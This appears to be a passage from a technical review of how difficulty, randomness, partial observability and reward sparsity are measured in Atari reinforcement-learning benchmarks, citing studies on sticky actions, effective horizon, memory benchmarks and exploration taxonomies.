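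Suppose a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action, each of which must take effect at once and has a 75% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 do is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen is affected much less, because a new action takes effect only a third of a frame late on average. If the agent chooses an action every four frames, the chance that the old action persists through all four is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%.

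Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

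The Brute scored roughly twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but it lost most of its score with sticky actions, while DQN's scores barely changed.

Sticky actions give weaker protection where timing matters less. A sequence with only five critical changes would still succeed 24% of the time, and they have no effect on a policy that holds the joystick in one position.

Machado and colleagues also meant sticky actions to leave the difficulty unchanged for agents that don't rely on memorisation, which is partly why they chose to repeat the previous action instead of substituting a random one. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random move near the edge can lose the player a life. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before it lands there, and the old movement will probably have stopped in time. Across 60 games, they found that both DQN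 and Sarsa(λ) scored lower in only three: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Breakout and Pong depend on moving a paddle to meet a ball in time, so even a short delay may matter. In these games, sticky actions change the difficulty as well as discouraging memorisation, and the experimenters did not choose the size of that change.

### Game modes and difficulty switches

The console had physical switches for choosing a game's mode and difficulty. For years the ALE used only the default positions, but Machado and colleagues released a version that lets researchers select any single-player combination. Freeway, for instance, has eight modes and two difficulty settings.

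The mode and difficulty switches are the nearest thing to a built-in difficulty control, but they are coarse. Of the 60 games that Machado and colleagues list, 29 have one difficulty setting, 21 have two, and the other ten have three or four. Twelve games have only one difficulty setting and one mode, so their switches offer no choice. These include Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two of the games for which researchers would most like an easier version to find out where agents fail.

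There are more modes, with 33 in Asteroids and 16 in Space Invaders, but they don't form a scale. A mode may change how objects move or give the player new actions, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo note that modes are not tied to difficulty. They also say that difficulty settings are not comparable across games, so a step between settings in Boxing can't be treated as equal to one in Alien. The variants are more useful for testing whether skill transfers between similar games, which is why Machado and colleagues introduced them.

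### Settings outside the cartridge

Researchers also change a game's difficulty, often without meaning to, through the software between the agent and the emulator. In Castro's experiments, DQN's scores depended heavily on settings such as frame skip, the set of available actions and whether losing a life ends the episode.

With a frame skip of four, the agent has fewer decisions to make but can't react between them. Frame skip also affects how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away is 150 decisions ahead and keeps 22% of its value. Without frame skipping, it is 600 decisions ahead and keeps 0.2%. A researcher who changes the frame skip to test an agent's reactions therefore also changes how far ahead it looks, unless they adjust the discount factor too.

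In Phoenix, many of the 18 joystick actions duplicate one another, and the reduced set has eight. Removing the duplicates does not change the game, but the network has fewer values to learn, and random exploration no longer favours the moves with the most duplicates. The ALE changes Pong and Breakout more fundamentally. People played them with a paddle controller that turned continuously, while the standard interface allows only discrete steps left and right. Castro warns that such choices can make a game harder or easier than its designers intended.

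Ending an episode when the agent loses a life might help it learn that dying is bad, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that this can hurt performance, and they advise against it. Two popular libraries, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, end episodes this way by default.

### Attempts to measure difficulty

If researchers can't set a game's difficulty, they could still try to measure it. The most ambitious definition comes from Platanios and colleagues. They imagine the learning algorithm $\pi^*$ that earns the highest expected reward in an environment $\mathcal{E}$, and define

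$$\text{complexity}(\mathcal{E}) = K(\pi^*),$$

where $K$, the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that implements it. The idea is that a narrow, specialised program can succeed in a simple environment, while a complex environment demands a more general learner. The definition also separates a complicated game from a demanding one, because an intricate game may have a very simple best strategy.

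Researchers cannot use this definition to rank Atari games, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general and they would first have to find the best possible learner for each game. A short program may also be extremely hard to discover. For example, the best program for opening a safe with a 20-digit combination is very short because it only has to contain the combination, but a learner that doesn't know the combination may need up to $10^{20}$ attempts.

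*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, avoids these problems by inferring difficulty from results. A question that only the strongest students answer correctly is probably hard, and a student who answers hard questions is probably strong. The method estimates both at once. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* applies this to Atari by treating games as questions and learning techniques as students. A technique passes a game if it at least matches the human reference, and its chance of doing so is

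$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the technique's ability, $b$ is the game's difficulty and $a$ is its *discrimination*, which describes how sharply the game separates weak techniques from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. As *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) explains, such estimates allow a tester to choose the tasks best suited to whoever is taking the test.

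The model could be fitted to 41 of the 49 games. The exceptions were Krull, which every technique passed, and the seven games that every technique failed, so the method gave no difficulty value to the hardest games. If every agent in the sample matched Agent57, a modern agent that beats the human reference on all 57 standard games, the model could not be fitted to any game.

Four of the 41 games had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker techniques were more likely to pass. One was Tennis, which had the highest difficulty value, 8.22, and a discrimination of −0.13. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that this is because an agent can avoid heavy losses by never serving. Machado and colleagues report that Sarsa(λ) finished Tennis with −0.1 points, while DQN, which usually performs comparably, scored −23.9, almost the maximum loss. The label "most difficult" is misleading because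 a high $b$ doesn't mean a hard game when discrimination is negative. With the values for Tennis, the formula gives a technique of ability 0 a 74% chance of passing.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that all the estimates depend on which agents and games are in the sample. Their sample contained many variants of DQN, so its difficulty values partly reflect which games are hard for DQN. *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) uses a version of the model based on total reward instead of a pass or fail. That version would keep more of the information in Atari scores, but the difficulty estimates would still depend on the sample.

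### Predicting difficulty from random play

A measure would be more useful if it could predict how hard a task will be before anyone trains an agent on it. Furuta and colleagues try to do this with random policies. They fill a policy network with random settings $\theta$, run it for many episodes without training, record the total rewards, and repeat this with many other settings. *Policy information capacity* (PIC) is the amount of information that the total reward $R$ and the settings $\Theta$ give about each other:

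$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the results are. PIC is high when different policies get different rewards but each policy gets much the same reward every time. This should help a learner tell good changes to its policy from bad ones.

PIC does not distinguish between rewards that are easy to lower and rewards that are easy to raise, so Furuta and colleagues also define a variant, POIC. It replaces the reward with a yes-or-no variable for whether an episode was "optimal", and the probability of a yes rises as the reward approaches the maximum. On 12 control tasks, POIC had a correlation of 0.807 with the average performance of trained agents. The correlation was only 0.372 for the variance of the rewards, and PIC's was also much lower than POIC's. With only 12 tasks, the true correlation for POIC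 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

Furuta and colleagues did not test POIC on Atari games, and it would probably work poorly on some of them. If random policies never score, every policy gets the same result and the capacity is zero. A zero would correctly mark Montezuma's Revenge as hard, but a game ten times harder would also get zero. POIC also depends on how the random policies are drawn, and it measures difficulty at the start of learning, which may differ from difficulty at later stages.

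Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, did use Atari. In the worst case, a task with $A$ actions and $T$ time steps may require a learner to try almost all $A^T$ sequences of actions. Agents usually need far fewer, and Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with a simple algorithm called GORP, which works as follows:

1. From the current state, try every sequence of $k$ actions.
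2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end of the episode. Do this $m$ times and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move on one step and start again.

This takes $T^2 A^k m$ steps of play, which equals $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. The *effective horizon* is the smallest possible value of that last exponent:

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of random playouts GORP needs for at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For example, with three actions, one step of lookahead and 81 playouts per action, the effective horizon is $1 + \log_3 81 = 5$.

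The effective horizon is about as long as the episode if only one sequence of actions brings any reward, but very short if every correct action brings a reward. It stays short even if all those rewards arrive together at the end, because a correct action still raises the average total reward when random play follows it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 deterministic tasks, 67 of them shortened Atari games, for which they built complete tables of states and transitions. They trained DQN and PPO, another widely used algorithm, on each task for up to five million steps. Where the algorithms found the best policy, the predicted and actual training times had a rank correlation of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with only 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case formula. DQN's training times predicted PPO's with a correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon was about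 as informative as running another algorithm. It also predicted correctly in 86% of cases whether each algorithm would succeed.

The effective horizon is better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at predicting exact training times. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, with three actions, it is at most 10.2, which implies a training time of no more than about 180 million steps. That is far below the worst case of about $10^{25}$, but PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million. Predictions were also weaker for the effect of adding rewards to guide the agent, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

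Calculating the effective horizon requires the full table, which for some tasks had tens of millions of states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore kept episodes between 10 and 200 steps long, and the calculation is far from feasible for a full Atari game. They could still run GORP on deterministic versions of seven full games. It beat both PPO and DQN on two of the games and at least one of those algorithms on three more.

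GORP, like the Brute, produces a fixed list of actions, so the effective horizon measures how hard it is to find a good list. The measure doesn't account for generalisation, the use of experience in one state to act well in similar ones, which is a large part of what a general agent is supposed to do. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to tasks with randomness, where a fixed list is not enough.

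### Varying the type of randomness

Sticky actions add only one kind of randomness, and an agent that copes with it may not cope with others. *STORI* modifies Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist so that researchers can choose the kind and the amount. It distinguishes five sources of uncertainty:

- The environment may carry out a different action from the one the agent chose, as with sticky actions.
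- Random events may occur that have nothing to do with the agent's action. In Breakout, for example, the ball may have a 15% chance of bouncing off a brick without destroying it.
- The rules may change over time, suddenly or gradually.
- The agent may have to work out the state from a complicated picture, as it does in ordinary Atari games.
- Part of the state may be missing from the picture, for example because half the screen is hidden.

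Barsainyan and colleagues trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, for 100,000 steps on each version. Both learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. In standard Breakout, DreamerV3 averaged 60.7 points and STORM 24.2. With random events, performance fell to 15% of its former level. The 15% chance that a brick survives a hit can't alone explain this drop, since an agent that hit bricks as often as before would lose only about 15% of its score. The world models also greatly underestimated how much outcomes varied in the altered game.

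The size of any drop is uncertain because there were only three training runs per version and DreamerV3's score in standard Breakout had a standard deviation of 41.9. Barsainyan and colleagues left agents without a world model, such as DQN, out of the comparison because these agents need much more computation to give meaningful results.

Performance fell less in Boxing than in Breakout. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute this to Boxing's larger set of actions, many of them similar in effect, and to the chance to retreat and recover after a mistake. That is plausible, but the games differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm it. Comparing versions of the same game is more informative. DreamerV3 did no worse in Boxing when the score and clock were hidden, averaging 86.9 points compared with 84.2 when they were visible. When most of the right half of the screen was hidden, the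 agents learned to keep their opponent in the part they could see.

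## Partial observability: how much memory the games require

Barsainyan and colleagues hid half the screen from the agent. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary Atari games are already partially observable. Castro argues that the ALE should be treated as partially observable. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023), in *POPGym*, class it as fully or nearly fully observable, and Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, write that frame stacking "largely mitigates" partial observability. An agent that can see everything it needs can score well without remembering anything, so its score is no evidence that it could handle a task that requires memory.

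### One screen, four screens or the console's memory

The two sides agree on most of the facts, but Castro is referring to the individual screens that the ALE returns, while Morad and colleagues are referring to stacks of four screens. Tang and colleagues point out that the ALE is an MDP "under-the-hood", meaning inside the emulator.

According to *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory fully describe the state of a game. With sticky actions, one must add the previous action. Tang and colleagues infer from the small size of this state that an agent with memory should be able to simulate the games perfectly. But a game can have a simple, definite state that the player doesn't see, as in any card game with hidden hands.

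Castro's claim implies that frame stacking is a form of short-term memory that researchers have added. The claim also matters for methods that learn a world model, because their theory may assume they predict true states. Castro takes DQN's sensitivity to frame stacking and skipping as evidence. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a larger stack also changes the network's input and a different frame skip also changes how often the agent can act.

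Hausknecht and Stone considered the 49 games from the 2015 DQN paper and could not identify any that were partially observable given the last four frames. They had no doubt that Blackjack, in which the dealer's cards are hidden, was partially observable, but the ALE did not support it at the time.

Pong shows why a short stack of screens often suffices. As in Breakout, one screen doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but adding the previous screen does. If the ball was 80 pixels from the left edge in the previous screen and is 84 pixels from it now, it is moving right and, without a bounce, will be at about 88 in the next one.

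Montezuma's Revenge is harder to classify. The player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys and opening doors, and the screen shows one room at a time. Shortly after the player enters a new room, the four stacked pictures contain nothing from the old one. Morad and colleagues still call the game nearly fully observable because the screen displays the score and the player's inventory. An agent that can see a key in its inventory does not need to remember picking it up. But these displays omit some of what the player has done. If two doors are worth the same number of points, for example, the score does not show which one the player has opened.

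Whether that gap matters depends on how the agent plays. If it always takes the same route, it may be able to choose where to go next from the current room and the inventory alone, but if it explores in a different order each time, it has to remember which rooms it has already emptied.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, make this distinction precise. A policy's *memory length* is the smallest number of recent observations, with the actions between them, that determines what it does. The task has memory lengths of its own, $m_{\text{reward}}$ and $m_{\text{transit}}$, which are how far back one must look to predict the next reward and the next observation. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ that needs the least memory, they prove that

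$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}).$$

Playing a game optimally can require much less memory than predicting what it will show. In Montezuma's Revenge, predicting what a room will look like on a second visit may require a long memory, even if the best route never returns there. Ni and colleagues judge that Atari games need minimal memory because the games closely resemble MDPs. They estimate memory lengths by hand from a task's rules, since no existing program can calculate them for an arbitrary task.

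### Single frames and flickering screens

Hausknecht and Stone ran an early test of whether learned memory could replace the frame stack. They gave DQN a *recurrent* layer, which carries information from one step to the next, and showed the resulting agent, DRQN, only one frame at a time. They trained it on ten-step sequences.

On nine standard games, DRQN did about as well as Hausknecht and Stone's own version of DQN with four stacked frames. The difference was statistically significant in only two games: Frostbite, where DRQN scored 2,875 points to DQN's 519, and Beam Rider, where it scored 3,269 to DQN's 6,923. Hausknecht and Stone had not expected DRQN to do better overall, since they believed that four frames already revealed the state in all nine games.

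Flickering Pong creates a real need for memory by blanking out each screen with a probability of one half. Fewer than two of any four consecutive frames are visible 31% of the time, so a four-frame stack often fails to show which way the ball is going. Over ten frames, the figure falls to about 1%. DRQN averaged 12.1 points in Flickering Pong, compared with −9.9 for DQN.

Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for recurrence, and DQN again did significantly better in Beam Rider. But when agents trained on normal screens were tested on flickering ones, DRQN lost a smaller share of its score than DQN did.

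Flickering hides information that usually reappears within a few frames, so it tests whether an agent can combine what it saw over the last fraction of a second, rather than whether it can remember something for minutes.

### Why scores do not measure the need for memory

An agent's improvement when it gains a memory does not cleanly measure how partially observable a game is, because adding memory also changes the network in other ways. For example, the network may have more parameters or be harder to train.

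In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested agents on masked control tasks, where they hid either the positions or the velocities of a simulated body's parts from the agent moving it. More often than not, recurrent agents that saw part of the state beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. The recurrent agents had no more information than the memoryless ones, so their networks must have been better at learning these tasks for some other reason. Performance in one such task also rose with the width of the network.

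Morad and colleagues found something similar in a pole-balancing task with the positions hidden. An agent with no memory nearly solved the easy version when its input included the number of steps elapsed, although the step count alone is not enough to work out where the pole is.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate these effects by building each game in two versions, or twins. One shows the agent everything it needs and the other hides some of it, but the rules, picture size and actions are the same. Let $J$ be the expected return, $\pi$ the policy, $f$ the memory network, $\mathcal{M}$ the fully observable twin and $\mathcal{P}$ the partially observable one. They define

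$$\text{Gap} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal{M}) - J(f,\pi,\mathcal{P}), \qquad \text{Bias} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal{M}) - J(\pi,\mathcal{M}).$$

The *observability gap* is what an agent with memory loses when information is hidden. The *memory bias* is what adding memory does to the score when there is nothing to remember. Rearranging the two definitions gives

$$J(f,\pi,\mathcal{P}) = J(\pi,\mathcal{M}) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap},$$

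so two agents can get the same score in the partially observable game for different reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the memory networks GDN and MinGRU averaged 0.469 and 0.471. GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller, which suggests that it was better at recovering the hidden information, but its bias was 0.091 worse, which cancelled the advantage.

The bias was negative for all seven memory networks that Wang and colleagues tested, but recurrence often helped in Tao and colleagues' masked control tasks. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative bias may arise because the networks' estimates of future reward depended heavily on old screens, even when the current screen contained everything relevant. Adding noise to a single past frame could change a trained agent's actions much later. An Atari agent with more memory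 than its game requires might be affected in the same way.

### Testing whether memory can help

Tao and colleagues propose checking that a task is *memory-improvable* before using it to compare memory methods. A task is memory-improvable if agents do better when they receive more information about the state, other things being roughly equal.

Their example is a one-player version of the board game Battleship. In their benchmark, four ships covering 14 squares lie at random on a ten-by-ten grid, and the agent fires at one new square at a time until it has hit all 14. Each shot costs 1 point and finishing earns 100. The agent can receive one of three levels of information:

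- *Last shot:* where it last fired and whether it hit.
- *Perfect memory:* a grid showing every hit and miss so far.
- *Full state:* the same grid with the ships' positions marked.

The test then works as follows:

1. Train a memoryless agent that sees only the last shot. Its score is the floor.
2. Find the score that is possible with a perfect memory, for example by giving an otherwise similar agent the grid of hits and misses. This is the ceiling.
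3. Compare the two. A large gap means that the missing information matters and that memory could supply it. A small gap means either that the information matters little or that something else is holding both agents back.
4. Train an agent that has memory but sees only the last shot, and see how far it rises from the floor towards the ceiling.

The result can be written as a share, in the same form as the human-normalised score:

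$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the memoryless agent needs 80 shots on average, the agent with perfect memory needs 50, and the agent under test needs 62. Their scores are 20, 50 and 38. The agent under test has closed $(38-20)/(50-20)$, or 60%, of the gap between the other two.

The choice of ceiling makes a large difference. An agent with the full state can sink every ship in 14 shots and score 86. If that score is the ceiling, the agent discussed above has closed only 27% of the gap, and even an agent that remembered every shot perfectly would close only 45%, because memory does not reveal ships the agent has not yet found. Tao and colleagues therefore set the ceiling for Battleship at the average score of a strategy that makes the best use of past hits and misses. In Pong, by contrast, recent screens show the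 ball's position and direction, so an agent can in principle reach a full-state ceiling.

A ceiling can also be too low if the full-state agent has a weaker network than the agent with memory, as in many of the masked control tasks. The agent with memory can then close more than 100% of the gap. Tao and colleagues gave the full-state agent a recurrent network as well in the two masked control tasks they kept in their benchmark.

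The test would be hard to apply to Atari because the full state comes in a different format from the screen. The obvious source of the full state is the console's RAM, but *Marti-5* (2025), which describes an agent that plays from those bytes, notes that agents typically learn better from the screen. The screen directly shows where objects are relative to each other, which the bytes only encode. An agent given the full state might therefore score below one given a single frame, and that result would not show whether memory helps. Castro's comparison of different frame stacks avoids the change of format, but it can only detect a need for very recent information.

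### Benchmarks that control what the agent sees

*Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (Shao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) keeps the original games but lets the agent see them only through a movable window. By default, the window is 100 pixels square, or about 30% of the screen. The agent steers the window while playing the game. Researchers can change the window's size and speed, add a second window, or blur the area outside instead of hiding it.

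Shao and colleagues trained agents with and without a recurrent layer for 40 million frames on ten games. All of them also received four stacked frames. The scores for five of the games were:

| Game | Full screen, recurrent | Window, recurrent | Window, not recurrent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,786 | 1,452 | 1,362 | 719 |
| Beam Rider | 5,215 | 454 | 445 | 364 |
| Breakout | 369 | 0.9 | 119 | 1.7 |
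| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,239 | 837 | 1,200 | 307 |
| Q\*bert | 5,173 | 187 | 549 | 164 |

The window makes little difference in Asteroids but ruins play in Beam Rider and Q\*bert. Enemies in Beam Rider shoot from about 100 pixels away, so an agent watching its own ship sees their bullets but not the enemies themselves. Widening the window from 100 to 130 pixels raised the score from 427 to 1,498.

The recurrent layer helped in only five of the ten games, and in Breakout the recurrent agent did worse than random play. The drops in score can't be attributed to memory alone, because the agent also has to learn where to look and choose from a much larger set of actions. A second window raised the score in two of the four games tested and lowered it in the other two. Shao and colleagues suspect that the extra view helps but the extra actions make learning harder.

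POPGym instead offers 15 small tasks with simple observations, so that researchers can train many agents with little compute. In one, the agent must repeat what it saw a fixed number of steps ago. In another, it plays the card game Concentration and must remember the value and position of cards it has turned over. Each task has at least three difficulty settings, and what the agent must remember, and for how long, varies across the tasks and settings.

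Morad and colleagues compared 13 networks on these tasks, which are scored from −1 to 1. The best, a recurrent network called a GRU, averaged 0.349, compared with 0.190 for frame stacking and 0.067 for a network with no memory. But the network with no memory scored highest on almost all the maze tasks, probably because an agent can explore most of a maze by following its walls. In Battleship, all 13 networks had nearly the same score. Morad and colleagues suspected that the learning algorithm, PPO, was the cause. Tao and colleagues attribute such results to untuned settings, and found that memory did help in Battleship after tuning.

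Tao and colleagues' own benchmark, POBAX, includes only tasks that passed their test for memory improvability. They range from simulated robots seen through a camera to mazes where the agent sees only six squares. One task is a version of the survival game Crafter with the inventory cropped out of the picture, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. This removes the kind of display that makes Montezuma's Revenge nearly fully observable. All three memory methods they tried scored between the floor and the ceiling. POBAX comes with recommended settings for each task, and a task might not be memory-improvable under other settings. Forager, a grid world, lets researchers adjust how far the agent can see.

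POPGym Arcade, Wang and colleagues' collection of twins, looks most like Atari. It has ten base games, including a Breakout with a disappearing ball. Frame stacking is enough for that game and for one with flickering obstacles, but the other eight can require information from any earlier point in the episode.

None of these designs fully separates remembering from *credit assignment*, working out which earlier action led to a reward. Ni and colleagues do this with two versions of a *T-maze*, a long corridor that ends in a junction. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start whether the goal will be up or down at the junction, then walks the corridor and has to recall the signal at the end. It gets an immediate penalty whenever it falls behind on the way, so memory is the only difficulty.

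In the active version, the signal is one step to the left of the start, so the agent must first move away from the junction to read it. The agent has to remember the signal and also learn that reading it was worthwhile, even though the benefit comes only at the end of the episode.

Ni and colleagues compared an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a transformer, which can look back directly at earlier observations. In the passive maze, the transformer succeeded even when it had to remember the signal for 1,500 steps, while the LSTM began to fail at 250. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) calculates that frame stacking needs two more frames than the corridor has steps and proposes letting the agent learn which frames to keep.

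In the active maze, both networks failed at 250 steps. The transformer could remember for far longer than that and was reaching the junction, so the remaining obstacle was credit assignment. A transformer with more layers did better at about 100 steps but still failed at long distances.

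## Reward sparsity and why it is not the same as hard exploration

Researchers often blame sparse reward when an agent fails at a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, but Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, point out that only a handful of papers on the subject define it. The phrase can refer to any of four properties:

- *Reward sparsity* is how rarely a given policy receives a reward other than zero.
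- *Delay* is the time between an action and the reward it affects.
- *Credit-assignment difficulty* is how hard it is to work out which earlier actions led to a reward.
- *Exploration difficulty* is how much experience an agent needs before it comes across behaviour worth learning.

For a policy $\pi$, the frequency of reward is

$$d_\pi = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{steps with non-zero reward}]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{steps}]},$$

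and the reward is sparse for that policy if $d_\pi$ is small. The definition has to include the policy because a skilled player and a random one can meet reward at very different rates in the same game.

### Three tasks with one reward at the end

Three hypothetical tasks each last $N$ steps, offer two actions at each step, and give either one point or nothing at the end. In Walk, both actions always lead forward, so the agent always gets the point. In Lock, only one action leads forward at each step, and a single mistake forfeits the point. In Fork, only the first action affects whether the agent gets the point.

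| Task | Rewards per step, successful player | Random player's chance, $N=10$ | Random player's chance, $N=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | $1/N$ | 1 | 1 |
| Lock | $1/N$ | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Fork | $1/N$ | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

For a successful player, the reward is equally sparse in all three. For a random player with $N = 10$, it comes once in 10 steps in Walk, once in 20 in Fork and once in 10,240 in Lock.

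Lock is a hard exploration problem, but an agent that has opened it once can repeat the same actions. Fork is easy to explore, since a random player wins half the time, but it is harder to learn from. The winning episodes have only the first action in common, and the agent has to compare many episodes to discover this. The active T-maze poses a similar problem and also requires memory.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, study a related distinction mathematically. In their model, an agent makes a series of movements and gets most of its reward for finishing close to a target. They call the reward spatially sparse if few actions earn it, and temporally sparse if it comes only after a series of actions. If the agent initially finishes at a distance $d$ from the target, and $d$ is fairly large, the learning time grows roughly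 as

$$t \propto \frac{e^{\beta d^2/2}}{d^2},$$

where $\beta$ is larger for smaller targets. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that starts 6 units off needs about 180,000 times as long as one that starts 3 units off. The number of movements hardly affects this time. Late reward only adds a shorter phase in which the agent, having learned to reach the target, straightens its path.

This result depends on the movements adding up, so that many sequences reach the target. In Lock only one sequence works, and each extra step doubles the number of possible sequences. The model therefore supports the view that learning is slow when successful behaviour is rare, but it doesn't show that long tasks are generally easy.

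### Recent attempts to measure sparsity

Molinghen and Lenaerts define *reward density* without reference to a policy. They draw a task as a graph with a link for every possible transition, then divide the number of rewarded links by the total. One of their grid worlds has 101 links, three of them rewarded, so its density is 0.0297. Disabling four unrewarded links raises the density to 0.0309, but a random explorer then reaches the exit less often, presumably because the missing moves were useful routes. This counterexample shows that higher density doesn't always make a task easier, although the change in density is tiny and they chose the map to make this point.

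They also varied reward delay while keeping reward density fixed. Agents had to cross two laser beams to reach an exit, and received an extra reward for each crossing, either immediately or up to four steps later. Agents learned better policies as the delay got shorter.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also objects to measuring sparsity by counting rewards and proposes two alternatives. *Structural sparsity* concerns whether a simple machine could reproduce the rewards while leaving out the history an agent needs to solve the task. *Potential sparsity* concerns whether the immediate reward ranks the available actions correctly. In Lock, the immediate reward ranks them correctly only at the last step.

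These definitions are hard to apply to Atari. Computing reward density requires a complete graph of the game, which Laidlaw and colleagues could build only for shortened versions. The frequency $d_\pi$ is easier to estimate, by running the policy and counting, but its value depends on the policy.

### Four Atari games

In Montezuma's Revenge, reward is sparse for a random player and exploration is hard. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) reports that after 50 million frames a DQN agent had seen only two of the first level's 24 rooms.

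Venture also gives reward rarely, and in the same study DQN averaged only 55 points after 200 million frames. But in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trained Rainbow with equally simple exploration, and it went from 25 points after 10 million frames to 1,460 after 50 million, above the human reference of 1,187. Both agents faced the same rewards, so much of DQN's difficulty must have come from how it learned.

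Skiing has a different problem. Its score comes only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. Every completed run gets a score, so the agent doesn't have to find a hidden reward, but it must work out which of its many earlier movements made the score worse.

The weight an agent gives to a delayed penalty depends heavily on its discount factor. A penalty 30 seconds away keeps 1.1% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.99, and 96% with 0.9999. Badia and colleagues found that R2D2, an earlier agent, beat the human score on Skiing when they raised its discount factor to 0.9999, but the change made it unstable across the full set of games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls the standard reward in Skiing malformed as well as sparse, and changes it.

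Freeway gives a point each time a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. A player who moves up and down at random makes little progress and hardly ever scores. However, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cars only push the chicken back, so very crude policies can do well. Bellemare and colleagues ran a policy that held the joystick up for a total of 500,000 frames. The chicken reached the top 1,285 times, about once every six and a half seconds. At four frames per decision, that is a reward on about 1% of decisions. Reward is therefore extremely sparse under random play but fairly frequent under a fixed policy that ignores the screen.

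### The taxonomy of exploration games

Bellemare and colleagues classed 36 Atari games as easy, meaning that local exploration is enough to find a high-scoring policy, and 17 as hard. Their main example of local exploration is *ε-greedy*, the method DQN uses, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. They divided the easy games by whether the agent raises its score without achieving the stated aim of the game, and the hard games by whether reward is dense or sparse.

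Ten of the hard games, including Ms. Pac-Man, have dense reward. In these, an agent can collect points from the start and still fail to find a much better way of playing. The other seven hard games (Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture) became the usual test set for exploration methods.

Bellemare and colleagues called the taxonomy rough. They set no threshold for a high score or for sparse reward, so it leaves a lot to judgement. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) describes "sparse" and "dense" as qualitative labels.

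Some of the placements also look inconsistent with agents' scores. Skiing is listed among the easy games, in which agents like DQN supposedly match humans, but DQN scored −26,402 on it, well below random play. Freeway is listed as hard, yet DQN averaged 30.6 crossings, about the human score, while A3C, which explores differently, averaged zero. Ali Taïga and colleagues add that the hard games were labelled hard because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them, and that stronger learners no longer do badly on several of them. Testing a new agent on these seven games therefore partly measures whether it overcomes the weaknesses of an agent from 2015.

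### How clipping changes the reward

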